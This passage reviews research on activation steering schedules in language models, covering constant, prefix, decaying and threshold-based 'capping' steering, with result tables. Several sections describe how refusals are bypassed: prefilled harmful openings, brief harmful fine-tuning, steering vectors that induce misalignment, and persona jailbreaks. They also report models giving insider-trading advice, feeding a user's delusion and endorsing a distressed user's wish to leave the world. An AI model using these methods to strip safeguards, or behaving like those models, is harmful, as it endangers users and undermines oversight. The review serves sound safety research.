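Wei and colleagues then measured how much the damage depends on the text already written. With no steering, 82 percent of new passages were clean when the previous ten were clean, but 28 percent were clean when the previous ten were degenerate. Steering away from degenerate text at constant strength made no detectable difference. Checking each new passage with a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) and rewriting the bad ones raised the share of clean passages by about 15 percentage points when the context already contained degenerate text.

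This is a problem for constant steering over long outputs. Lowering the strength won't remove damage already in the text, and steering in the opposite direction may not help either. In the longest runs, of 8,464 passages, Wei and colleagues rejected bad passages before they entered the context, which cut the share judged degenerate by a factor of two to three. But this also loosened control. In the 529-passage runs, the correlation between intended and measured storminess fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

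### Twenty turns at a fixed setting

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of constant steering in conversation, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands, mathematics and negative reviews of art. They tested each method in 30 conversations of 20 turns, with at most 300 tokens per reply. Every conversation used the same follow-up questions, which made sense only in the context of earlier turns. The steered keys and values stayed in the cache from turn to turn.

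An AI judge scored whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three and last three turns:

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
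| Principal components | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The system prompt's influence wears off while the text stays fluent, as in the earlier studies of instruction drift. Constant steering with CAA keeps the concept in half the replies to the end, but the replies turn into loops. CAA would have looked perfectly stable in a test that scored only the concept. Even contrastive covariance steering, the paper's own method and the best in the table, loses 15 points of fluency.

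Linear-AcT degrades less than CAA, with fluency falling by only 7 points. It fits a map that moves activations from their usual range without the concept to their usual range with it, and applies this map at several layers instead of adding a vector. The smaller drop may be because the map can change an activation less when it is already in the target range.

Xenos and colleagues tuned every method on only the first turn. This resembles common practice, but it makes the later scores hard to interpret. CAA already produced many poor replies in the first three turns, so its strength may have been set too high from the start. The principal-components method, which steers along the directions in which the concept's examples vary most, has perfect fluency because it hardly steers. Retuning at turn 10 might have changed both results. The researchers also always used the most probable token and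 applied no repetition penalty, which makes loops more likely.

The sample is also small. Each end of an arrow is based on 90 replies from 30 conversations, so the best steering method's final lead over the system prompt, 80 to 71, is about eight replies. A separate study with 23 human raters found only a weak correlation (0.19) between their fluency ratings and the judge's for individual answers. Either problem could explain that final lead, but the fall from 65 to 13 is much too large for either to explain.

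### Why a cleaner direction helps

All three additive methods in the table (CAA, principal components and contrastive covariance steering) used the same code to add their vectors, with strength set as a fraction of the length of each token's activation. Each method's strength was tuned separately but stayed constant during the conversation, so the schedule can't explain the large difference between the methods.

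If the examples of a concept also tend to share a topic, a style or a length, CAA's vector includes those as well, and steering adds them to every token. Contrastive covariance steering tries to filter them out. It first measures how far the average for the target concept lies from the average of all the concepts. It then looks for directions along which examples of the target concept spread out but examples of the other concepts don't:

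A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

S measures how much a concept's examples spread in each direction around the common average, and r sets how heavily to penalise spread shared with other concepts. The method keeps the k directions that score highest on A and discards the part of the steering vector outside them.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by deliberately choosing examples so that about 90 percent came from a single topic, then building vectors with and without the filter. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, so about 72 percent of its squared length lay along that direction. Its score on a steering benchmark fell by 46 percent. The filtered vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12 percent.

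The less closely a steering vector matches the true concept direction, the more strength it needs and the more unwanted push it adds in other directions. Suppose a behaviour needs a push of 1 along the true direction. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to that direction needs strength 1.1 and adds an unwanted push of 0.5. With a similarity of 0.5, it needs strength 2 and adds an unwanted push of 1.7. Full steering repeats the unwanted push at every token. A developer can reduce the total by steering fewer tokens or using a cleaner vector, and the 20-turn results suggest improving the vector first. Xenos and colleagues still expect that conversations beyond 20 turns may need decaying strength.

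### Steering only at paragraph breaks

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found little sign of damage from steering that stays on throughout but acts on only 3 to 5 percent of tokens. The steering was intended to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, which tends to recheck its work repeatedly in paragraphs that open with "Wait" or "But".

The steering direction comes from a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in one piece of reasoning where the model was about to start a paragraph of doubt. The description at each point included a prediction of doubt, which Vitenko changed to a prediction that the solution would continue. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations produced from the original and edited descriptions. VERS adds this vector at paragraph breaks, scaled to the same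 length as the activation. That is the highest strength Xenos and colleagues tried, but VERS adds the vector only about 36 times per answer, while full steering can add a vector 6,000 times in a 20-turn conversation.

In a test on 120 questions, the effect of steering didn't fade. From the sixth paragraph to the fiftieth, between 39 and 47 percent of unsteered paragraphs opened with a doubt, compared with at most 0.5 percent of steered ones. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on. A random vector of the same length, added in the same places, had little effect on doubts or repetition. Steered answers were shorter, so fewer of them reached the later paragraphs, but the share of steered paragraphs opening with a doubt didn't rise across the earlier paragraphs either.

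Vitenko also tested directly whether the edited states build up in the cache. For 789 steered answers, the model processed the same 1.93 million tokens twice, once with steering and once without. Steering typically changed the probability of a token right after a steered break by a factor of several hundred. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and there the typical change was zero and 99.1 percent of probabilities changed by less than a fifth.

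The remaining 0.9 percent is about 17,000 tokens, or some 22 per answer. The experiments with opening words showed that changing a few tokens can redirect a whole line of reasoning, so the cached edits may have had some influence. They evidently didn't accumulate enough to make the answers incoherent, which Vitenko suggests is because of the gaps between edits. That is plausible, but no version applied the same vector at every token for comparison.

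Sparse steering changes which tokens are steered as well as the total amount of steering. At a paragraph break, the model either moves on or starts another check, and the first word it writes mostly determines the rest of the paragraph, so steering at that point can determine the next hundred tokens. Behaviours that depend on such choices are good candidates for this schedule. Tone and vocabulary, by contrast, are spread over every sentence, and random gaps in steering weakened emotion steering more than toxicity reduction.

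The schedule doesn't protect the model's ability to reason:

| Questions (Qwen3-1.7B) | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 45.8% | −0.8 points |
| MATH-500, harder problems | 31.3% | −3.1 points |
| Competition problems | 14.1% | −7.0 points |

The loss grows as problems get harder, probably because hard problems need some of the checks that VERS removes. On GSM8K, a prompt asking for concise answers saved 34.9 percent of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Vitenko also trained a probe to predict which checks would correct a mistake, and skipped steering at those checks. This preserved no more accuracy than skipping steering at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

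Too much strength causes loops even with gaps. When Vitenko raised the relative strength from its tuned value of 1.5 to 2, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model hit the token limit in 39 percent of its answers. On the small model, reversing the direction to add doubts made 55 percent of answers hit the limit at a strength that was safe in the original direction. *Generation Collapse* found the same asymmetry with CAA.

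### Restarts while the steering continues

Constant steering can also fail because the model stops following it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering every token towards something irrelevant. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly correct explanation.

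McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They count an answer as resistance only if it contains an explicit restart and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers and improved in about half of those, for a resistance rate of 3.8 percent. The four smaller models stayed below 1 percent. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. Because the measure excludes answers that drift back to the subject without an explicit restart, the true rate of recovery may be higher.

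Adding an instruction to stop and return to the subject after going off-topic raised the share of restarts to 31.7 percent and the resistance rate to 14.8 percent. Each restart was about as likely to succeed as before.

The frequency of restarts also depends on strength. Restarts are rare under weak steering, because there is little to correct, and under very strong steering, because the text becomes too repetitive for the model to recover. They are most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts score 30 out of 100. A developer who raises the strength to prevent restarts therefore moves the output closer to collapse.

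Off-topic text alone is enough to trigger a restart, so the model need not be detecting the interference in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues showed this with a prefilling control. They took the off-topic openings of steered answers, gave them to the same model as the start of its own reply and switched the steering off. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent in matched cases where steering continued. Steering made restarts not only rarer but also less successful. About 50 percent led to a better answer with steering, compared with about 95 percent without it.

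What keeps the answer on the subject afterwards is less clear, since the push is still there at every token. The words of the new attempt could be doing the work, so McKenzie and colleagues ran a matched-prefix control on 447 successful restarts. With steering on throughout, they scored how relevant the text was in three conditions:

| Text before the scored part | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
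| An on-topic passage of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues say the rest could come from the wording of the restart, internal mechanisms that the restart triggers, or both. In support of an internal cause, they found 26 features linked to self-correction, and switching these off cut the number of restarts by a quarter. Selection may also account for part of the gap, because the 447 restarts were chosen for having succeeded, while the comparison passages were not chosen by outcome.

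The prefilling result is fairly reassuring for helpful steering. If off-topic text triggers restarts, steering that fits the request, such as a politer tone in a customer-service reply, should rarely cause them. Restarts are a greater danger when steering works against the prompt. A model steered to refuse a harmful request might write half a refusal, treat it as a failure to answer, and start again by complying. McKenzie and colleagues did not test safety steering and name it as an open question. They also tested only ordinary chat models. Models trained to reason at length restart far more readily, even without steering.

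The right response to a restart depends on the purpose of the steering. If the steering has pushed the model off the subject, the control suggests turning it off at once, since restarts succeed almost twice as often without it. If the steering is meant to keep the model from doing harm, it is needed most at a restart, but a constant schedule can't increase its strength then.

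## Strong at the start, then weaker or absent

Steering only at the start avoids most of the build-up that makes constant steering risky. It can work if the opening of an answer largely determines the rest. An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with a bare number usually includes no intermediate steps.

### The first words of a refusal

Safety training provides the best-known evidence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to two chat models and to the base models behind them, which had no safety training. The Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues then supplied the opening of a refusal to the base models and let them continue. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

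| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the five-word opening, the Gemma base model gave fewer harmful answers than the safety-trained Gemma model gave on its own (2.1 percent).

Safety training seems to use this shortcut. When Qi and colleagues ran the chat and base models over the same harmful answers, the models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. This is probably because training rarely covers answers that start to comply and then refuse. People don't write such examples, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalise.

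The same finding is the main objection to relying on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues call such safety shallow because the models resist little once an answer is past its opening. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, which changed the first tokens most, raised the Llama chat model's rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. A refusal that depends on one steered token could be just as fragile.

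One remedy, training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, often made the models more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes only at a few early positions, but it replaces the refusal opening with an explicit assessment of the request, followed by a decision that governs the rest of the answer.

### One push that starts a chain of reasoning

Early steering can also make a model reason. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, told six models to answer without explanation. They then steered only the first generation step, using sparse-autoencoder features that respond to prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Steering raised the share of grade-school maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved from 24.5 percent to 73.3 percent, close to the 79.3 percent it solved when prompted to reason.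 Its steered answers averaged 83 tokens, compared with 234 for the prompted ones.

The steering worked at least partly by changing the first token. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first tokens without steering were numbers and a dollar sign. With steering, the most likely was "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution.

He and colleagues also tried steering at later steps. With a single feature, most of the effect disappeared after the first step. With ten features, it faded more gradually. This is direct evidence that early steering matters, but the task exaggerates how much. Some unsteered answers are only about three tokens long, so later steering can come after the model has already answered.

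The effect also held for a model trained to reason at length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One steering push raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 34.3 to 41.4 percent, with answers averaging 3,742 tokens. The model could already reason at that length, so the push only had to start the reasoning. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, steering added at most five points on the grade-school problems for any of the six original models.

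After steering starts a model reasoning, the model may still depend on the same features later. He et al. suppressed 25 reasoning features in Qwen3-4B while it read the prompt and wrote its answer. Accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, although the answers stayed long. Because the features were suppressed throughout, the test can't show when the model needed them.

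### What one or five tokens can keep

Zhu and Zhu ran the broadest test of prefix steering, using two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and two OLMo 3 models (7 and 32 billion). Three of their five tasks required a certain manner of answering: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive and being polite. The other two required a particular format in the last line of a maths solution.

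They steered either the last prompt token alone or five tokens starting with it, and compared the results with full steering, a system prompt and no steering. They did this both with steering that adds a vector and with COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

For each model and task, Zhu and Zhu used 50 examples to choose a layer and a strength. They tried nine layers and, for added vectors, four strengths from 0.01 to 10. They kept the setting that gave the most control while preserving at least 80 percent of unsteered capability.

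On the safety task with OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix gave most of the control of full steering with less loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro. A longer prefix added a little control but lowered accuracy further. Results were similar across most of the other models and tasks, although full steering sometimes gave stronger control. A system prompt also did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the two formats, while steering gave more control on safety and the other format.

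Zhu and Zhu then compared the prefixes with four other schedules on OLMo 3 7B: linear decay, exponential decay, and two adaptive rules. One adaptive rule was based on how much steering would change the next prediction, and the other on a classifier applied to the current activation. Some of the four schedules gave more control than a short prefix in several tasks, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering one token generally preserved more capability than steering five, but gave less control.

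This makes a short prefix a strong default, but it doesn't prove that the timing is responsible. The selection rule accepts any loss of capability down to the 80 percent floor in exchange for more control, so the rule itself may explain why a full-steering setting scores poorly on capability. The strengths are also ten times apart, so full steering may have had a good setting between 0.1 and 1 that was never tested. Total dose also differs. At strength 0.1, full steering gives a 512-token answer a total dose of about 51, while steering a single token gives at most 10. Steering five tokens in the middle of an answer would help separate timing from dose, but Zhu and Zhu did not include that comparison.

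The safety results don't answer the objection about shallow safety either. Zhu and Zhu always chose the most probable next token, but Qi and colleagues point out that random sampling can produce an unsafe opening by chance. Zhu and Zhu also didn't test whether a prefix-steered model would still refuse after an attacker had supplied the start of a harmful answer.

### A format that appears after the reasoning

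In the two formatting tasks, the desired behaviour comes long after steering has stopped. The models solved competition-style problems from the MATH-500 test, writing up to 4,096 tokens. They had to end with a separate line beginning "The answer is", with the answer either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. An AI judge accepted the format only in the last line.

Zhu and Zhu computed a difference-of-means vector at the last prompt token, using the same 50 problems with and without the format instruction. They chose the layer and strength on another 50 problems and tested on the remaining 400.

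Prefix steering still worked. The plain-text result is the stronger evidence because models often put maths answers in a box anyway. That tendency may also be why prompting was less effective for plain text.

The effect may last because the vector approximates the change that a written instruction would have made to the last prompt token. When the model writes the final line, it may be able to attend to that token's cached state much as it would attend to an instruction. The effect could also last through the generated text, if steering makes the model mention the format early or choose a style of solution that normally ends in plain text.

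### How a push can stand in for a prompt

Zhu and Zhu prove that changing one token can match the effect of an added instruction. In their proof, the steered token makes the contribution that the instruction would have made to a single attention head's weighted average.

Suppose the last prompt token has weight 1 and value 2, and the rest of the context has total weight 6 and average value 1. Adding an instruction token with weight 3 and value 6 makes the head's output

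(6 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 10 = 2.6

To get the same output without the instruction, steering can give the last prompt token the combined weight of the two tokens, 4, and their weighted average value, 5:

(6 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 10 = 2.6

A single vector has to change both the token's value and how much attention the token receives. The proof starts with a vector that produces the right value, then adds a second direction that changes the attention without changing the value. This works whenever such a direction exists.

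Later tokens have different queries, so the match must also hold when the query changes. Zhu and Zhu show that it stays exact as long as the query changes only in certain safe directions, which span at least 126 dimensions in a head with 128-dimensional queries. Outside them, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. Imitating a longer prompt or steering more tokens can leave fewer safe directions. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B were consistent with this. The error was very small at the original query, grew with distance from it, and tended to be larger when more tokens were involved.

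The proof assumes that the surrounding states stay fixed, including the query of the token that attends to them, but steering one layer of a real model changes the queries, keys and values in later layers. A layer also has many heads, and there may be no single vector that produces the right output for all of them together. The theory also leaves out positional encoding and normalisation, although the measurements included both.

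The exact vector also differs from case to case, but reusable difference-of-means vectors point partly in the same direction. Brief steering could therefore plausibly act like a prompt, though the argument for prefix steering depends on the behavioural tests.

### Trading duration for strength

In symbols, the earlier rule for replacing many weak pushes with one strong push is

β* = λ × (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the one position)

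Here λ is the strength used at every steered position, and β* is the strength needed at one of them. Suppose λ = 0.1, the steered positions together hold 0.30 of the head's attention, and the last prompt token holds 0.05. Then

β* = 0.1 × 0.30 / 0.05 = 0.6

Both versions add the same amount to the head's output, since 0.1 × 0.30 and 0.6 × 0.05 both equal 0.03.

The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Steering usually changes them, and the possible error grows with the strength and with how much the vector affects attention. Zhu and Zhu tested the rule on OLMo 3 7B by replacing steering at strength 0.1 over 128 positions with a single push. Of the strengths they tried, the one the rule predicted gave the smallest average error in the attention output.

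The rule applies to one moment in the answer. Under full steering, the number of steered positions keeps growing, so their share of attention usually grows while the first position's share shrinks. If the shares later became 0.60 and 0.01, β* would be 6, so no single fixed push can match full steering throughout a long answer. The rule also covers only what a token receives through attention from steered positions, and omits the vector that full steering adds to the current token itself.

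Zhu and Zhu don't use the rule to choose strengths for their behavioural tests. Matching full steering perfectly could reproduce the damage it does as well as the control it provides.

### Decay that is almost a prefix

Xie's schedule, α_t = α × (1/(1 + ωt))^k, lowers the strength quickly instead of switching it off. In the formula, ω is the rate of decay, but the paper's list of settings gives "steering weights" of ω = 600 for Gemma 2 2B and ω = 400 for Gemma 2 9B. These are almost certainly values of α, because a decay rate of ω = 600 with k = 3 would divide the strength by about 217 million after one step.

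With α = 600 and the earlier values of ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength passes 1 between steps 7 and 8. Linear and exponential decay from the same starting strength look very different:

| Step | Xie's formula | Exponential, τ = 128 | Linear, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 75 | 595 | 599 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 586 | 598 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 568 | 596 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 564 | 595 |

The exponential schedule that Zhu and Zhu tested loses only 6 percent of its strength by step 8, so results for one kind of decay don't apply to the other.

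Xie tested this schedule on two sets of maths word problems, among others. The table gives the percentage solved, counting the last number in the output as the answer:

| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 39.6 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 12.1 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature, decaying | 16.8 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 68.6 |
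| One added word, no steering | 16.4 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

The added word was "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one. In every column, adding it scored within about one point of steering with the decaying feature. Most of the effect of steering here could have come from choosing the first word, much as in the tests by He and colleagues. Steering therefore adds little on these tasks for a developer who can write that word into the answer. Worked examples in the prompt did much better than either steering or the added word.

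Faster decay worked better than slower decay. On the larger model, k = 3 gave the best score on GSM8K and k = 4 on SVAMP, while k = 1 and k = 2 did worse. On the smaller model, a constant strength of 600 made the output collapse into "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 kept some accuracy but did worse than decay.

That comparison favours decay because the constant strengths were high. With the settings in the first table, the decaying schedule's strengths add up to about 720, a total that constant steering at 200 exceeds by the fourth token. Much weaker constant steering might have avoided the collapse.

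Xie's instruction-following experiments used k = 0, which keeps the strength constant, so they are not evidence for decay. In those runs, steering raised the share of answers written entirely in lower case from 0 to 95.6 percent without any instruction in the prompt. Every word has to be in lower case, so the same task with decay would have been a useful test of whether the text can sustain a behaviour after the strength falls.

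### Brief steering can also remove safety

If brief steering can make a model refuse, brief steering in another direction might make it comply. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a vector taken from a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

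Cao and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added this vector to the original model while it processed the prompt and for the next three decoding steps. On two sets of harmful requests, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose sharply:

| Model | StrongREJECT, before → after | HEx-PHI, before → after |
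|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% → 23.3% | 0% → 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% → 57.5% | 4.3% → 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% → 20.5% | 4.3% → 34.0% |

For Qwen3.5-27B, these rates were higher than those of the fine-tuned model the vector came from (19.8 and 28.7 percent). The effect depended on the vector's direction, since vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase.

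The harmful share also depended on the steering strength. In a separate set of runs on Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 0.3 percent at strength 1 to a peak of 37.4 percent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5 because almost all the output was incoherent by then. The exact rates are uncertain, since these runs gave 12.8 percent at strength 3, compared with 23.3 percent in the table.

The result may reflect a loss of refusals more than broad misalignment. Both tests consist of harmful requests, so a model can score badly just by no longer refusing. Earlier work on emergent misalignment found that models could become worse on open-ended questions while still refusing such requests. If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, disrupting those tokens alone should produce much of the effect that Cao and colleagues measured.

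Their intervention also covered more tokens than one-token steering, because it included every token of the prompt. They did not compare it with full steering, so it is unclear how much of the harm was due to the brief schedule. The results do show that stopping after three steps doesn't guarantee safety. A developer who uses a short prefix still has to test whether the vector weakens refusals, including on requests unrelated to the behaviour it is meant to change.

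### Answers with more than one beginning

The first few tokens are not always the best ones to steer. Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering the tokens furthest from the wanted behaviour changed the output two to three times as much as steering the same small share of tokens chosen at random. They did not test a fixed prefix, so it is unclear whether their method would beat steering the same number of tokens at the start.

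A later point in a long answer may also work like a new beginning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer. Harmful answers were much easier to detect from the model's activations at that marker than from its activations at the words of the answer, and the signal became clearer as the harmful answer went on. A safety schedule could therefore create a new beginning partway through an answer instead of relying on the effect of the first one to last.

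The tests of early steering all cover single answers. Zhu and Zhu say that longer outputs and tasks needing control at several stages still have to be tested. In a multi-stage task, a developer could steer just the first few tokens of each stage. Steering five tokens in each of 20 stages would cover 100 tokens, or 0.5 percent of a 20,000-token run.

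## Correcting only when activations leave a normal range

A threshold rule checks every token but changes an activation only when its projection is past a set limit. This is meant to let steering respond to late events without altering text that needs no correction. For example, a user may write something on the ninth turn of a conversation that pulls a chatbot out of character. Steering that had stopped by then couldn't respond. Constant steering would still be on, but it would also have pushed every token of the eight earlier replies, which needed no help.

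### Three ways to correct a low projection

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call their rule activation capping:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is a steering vector of length one, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The rule is called a cap, but it sets a lower limit. Replacing min with max gives an upper limit.

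Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, propose two rules that push tokens beyond the threshold. For a token with projection p below the threshold m:

- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves p to a fixed target s.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves p to p + 2α(m − p).

With α = 1, StMP fully reflects the token across the threshold, so it ends as far above the threshold as it began below. With α = 0.5, StMP is identical to capping. The table compares the rules for a threshold of 4 and an StTP target of 6.

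| Projection before | Capping | StTP | StMP, α = 1 | Fixed push of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 3.9 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

All three rules leave the token at 5 alone, while the fixed push moves it to 8. The rules also differ just below the threshold. StTP adds 2.1 to a token at 3.9 and nothing to a token at 4.1, so a tiny difference in activation can cause a large difference in the push. Capping and StMP don't have this jump.

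Herbster and colleagues chose much stronger settings than those in this example. For honesty, they used StMP with α = 4, which would move the token at 1.5 to 21.5. Their StTP target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. They calculated the standard deviation from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still extreme. These rules use the normal range to determine when to act, but they can move a token well outside it.

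### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues designed capping to limit persona drift, in which a chatbot departs from its usual helpful character. Unlike instruction drift, persona drift can happen without a system prompt.

The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation in its default character minus the average of its role vectors. To produce these vectors, three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters were asked to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and the average activation over the remaining answers became the role's vector.

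This is a difference of means with a very broad set of contrasting examples, which should help to cancel features specific to individual roles, such as the ghost or jester. The direction along which the role vectors vary most is similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The roles are also arranged similarly along that direction in all three models, with evaluators and consultants near one end and bards and ghosts near the other.

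Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* provides some independent support for the idea behind the axis. It examines the sparse-autoencoder features that weakened most when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. Several relate to helpful-assistant personas, and OpenAI found that they causally affect aligned behaviour.

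### Drift that follows the conversation

Lu and colleagues tested when models leave the Assistant end by having other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. Coding and writing help caused only slight drift, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models much further from their usual position.

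Lu and colleagues then tested how well a user's message predicts the model's position on the axis in its next reply. Across 15,000 messages, the message's meaning explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written rather than on where the model was before. Requests for checklists or technical explanations keep the model in character, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe what being an AI feels like tend to move it out of character.

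Messages within one conversation resemble each other, so some of this predictive power may come from the conversation's overall subject. That would also help explain the low figure for change, because the position hardly moves between similar messages and most of the remaining movement could be noise.

A model can also return to its usual character without steering. In one case, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a jailbreak prompt, meant to get around its safety training, that told it to play a broker who helps with insider trading. Its position started far from the Assistant end, and it gave unethical advice. The position returned to the normal range after the user asked several ordinary how-to questions. Qwen refused the next harmful request, for help getting a fake passport, in half the runs.

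A schedule based only on token count is poorly suited to this kind of drift. Steering that decays exponentially with a constant of 128 tokens would be near zero long before the ninth reply. Steering that grew with length would be strong by then, but it would be just as strong in a coding conversation that never drifted. A threshold rule works without a prediction of when drift will start, and it stops steering when activations return to the normal range.

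A better fixed schedule to compare with capping would steer only the first few tokens of each reply, because the latest message strongly affects where the activations sit. Lu and colleagues compared capped conversations only with unsteered ones, so we don't know whether capping would work better than this schedule.

### How much capping prevents

Capping along this axis makes sense only if moving away from the Assistant end leads to harm. Lu and colleagues tested this by assigning a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Harmful answers were more common further away, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) because the role also mattered. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A threshold on this axis will therefore also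 restrain harmless characters, including ones a novelist might ask for.

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 answers, some in the models' default character and some in other roles. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles with different ranges of layers, and the 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. They found that the method needs several layers at once to have a useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

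With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores did not fall overall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work, *assistant axis*, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent.

Many jailbreaks still work. Between 65 and 89 percent of jailbreaks succeeded on the unsteered models, so a 60 percent reduction would leave about 26 to 35 percent succeeding. Lu and colleagues also picked the best settings using the same tests they report, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

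The benchmarks consist of short tasks, so the evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with the same user messages but with capping switched on. In one, unsteered Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening an AI, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, unsteered Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen hedged its answers and Llama recognised the signs of distress. Because the user messages were fixed, the replays can't show how the conversations would have continued if the users had responded to the new replies.

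The rule may also act more often than the term "normal range" suggests. Lu and colleagues say the threshold is close to the model's average position when it acts as the Assistant. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the threshold and are corrected. Capping adds only the shortfall, so most of these corrections would be small, which may be why the benchmark scores held up.

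### Five and ten turns against a hostile prompt

Herbster and colleagues compared threshold rules with their version of constant steering, which they call fixed-coefficient steering. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it either to conceal a failure or to be dismissive towards a distressed user, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. For each trait, they trained a classifier on activations from 50 scenarios. They took the steering direction from the classifier and used its dividing line between good and bad answers as the threshold.

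An AI judge scored single answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores when each method steered all tokens, including the prompt, and when it steered only the generated tokens:

| Condition | Honesty, all tokens | Honesty, generated only | Compassion, all tokens | Compassion, generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
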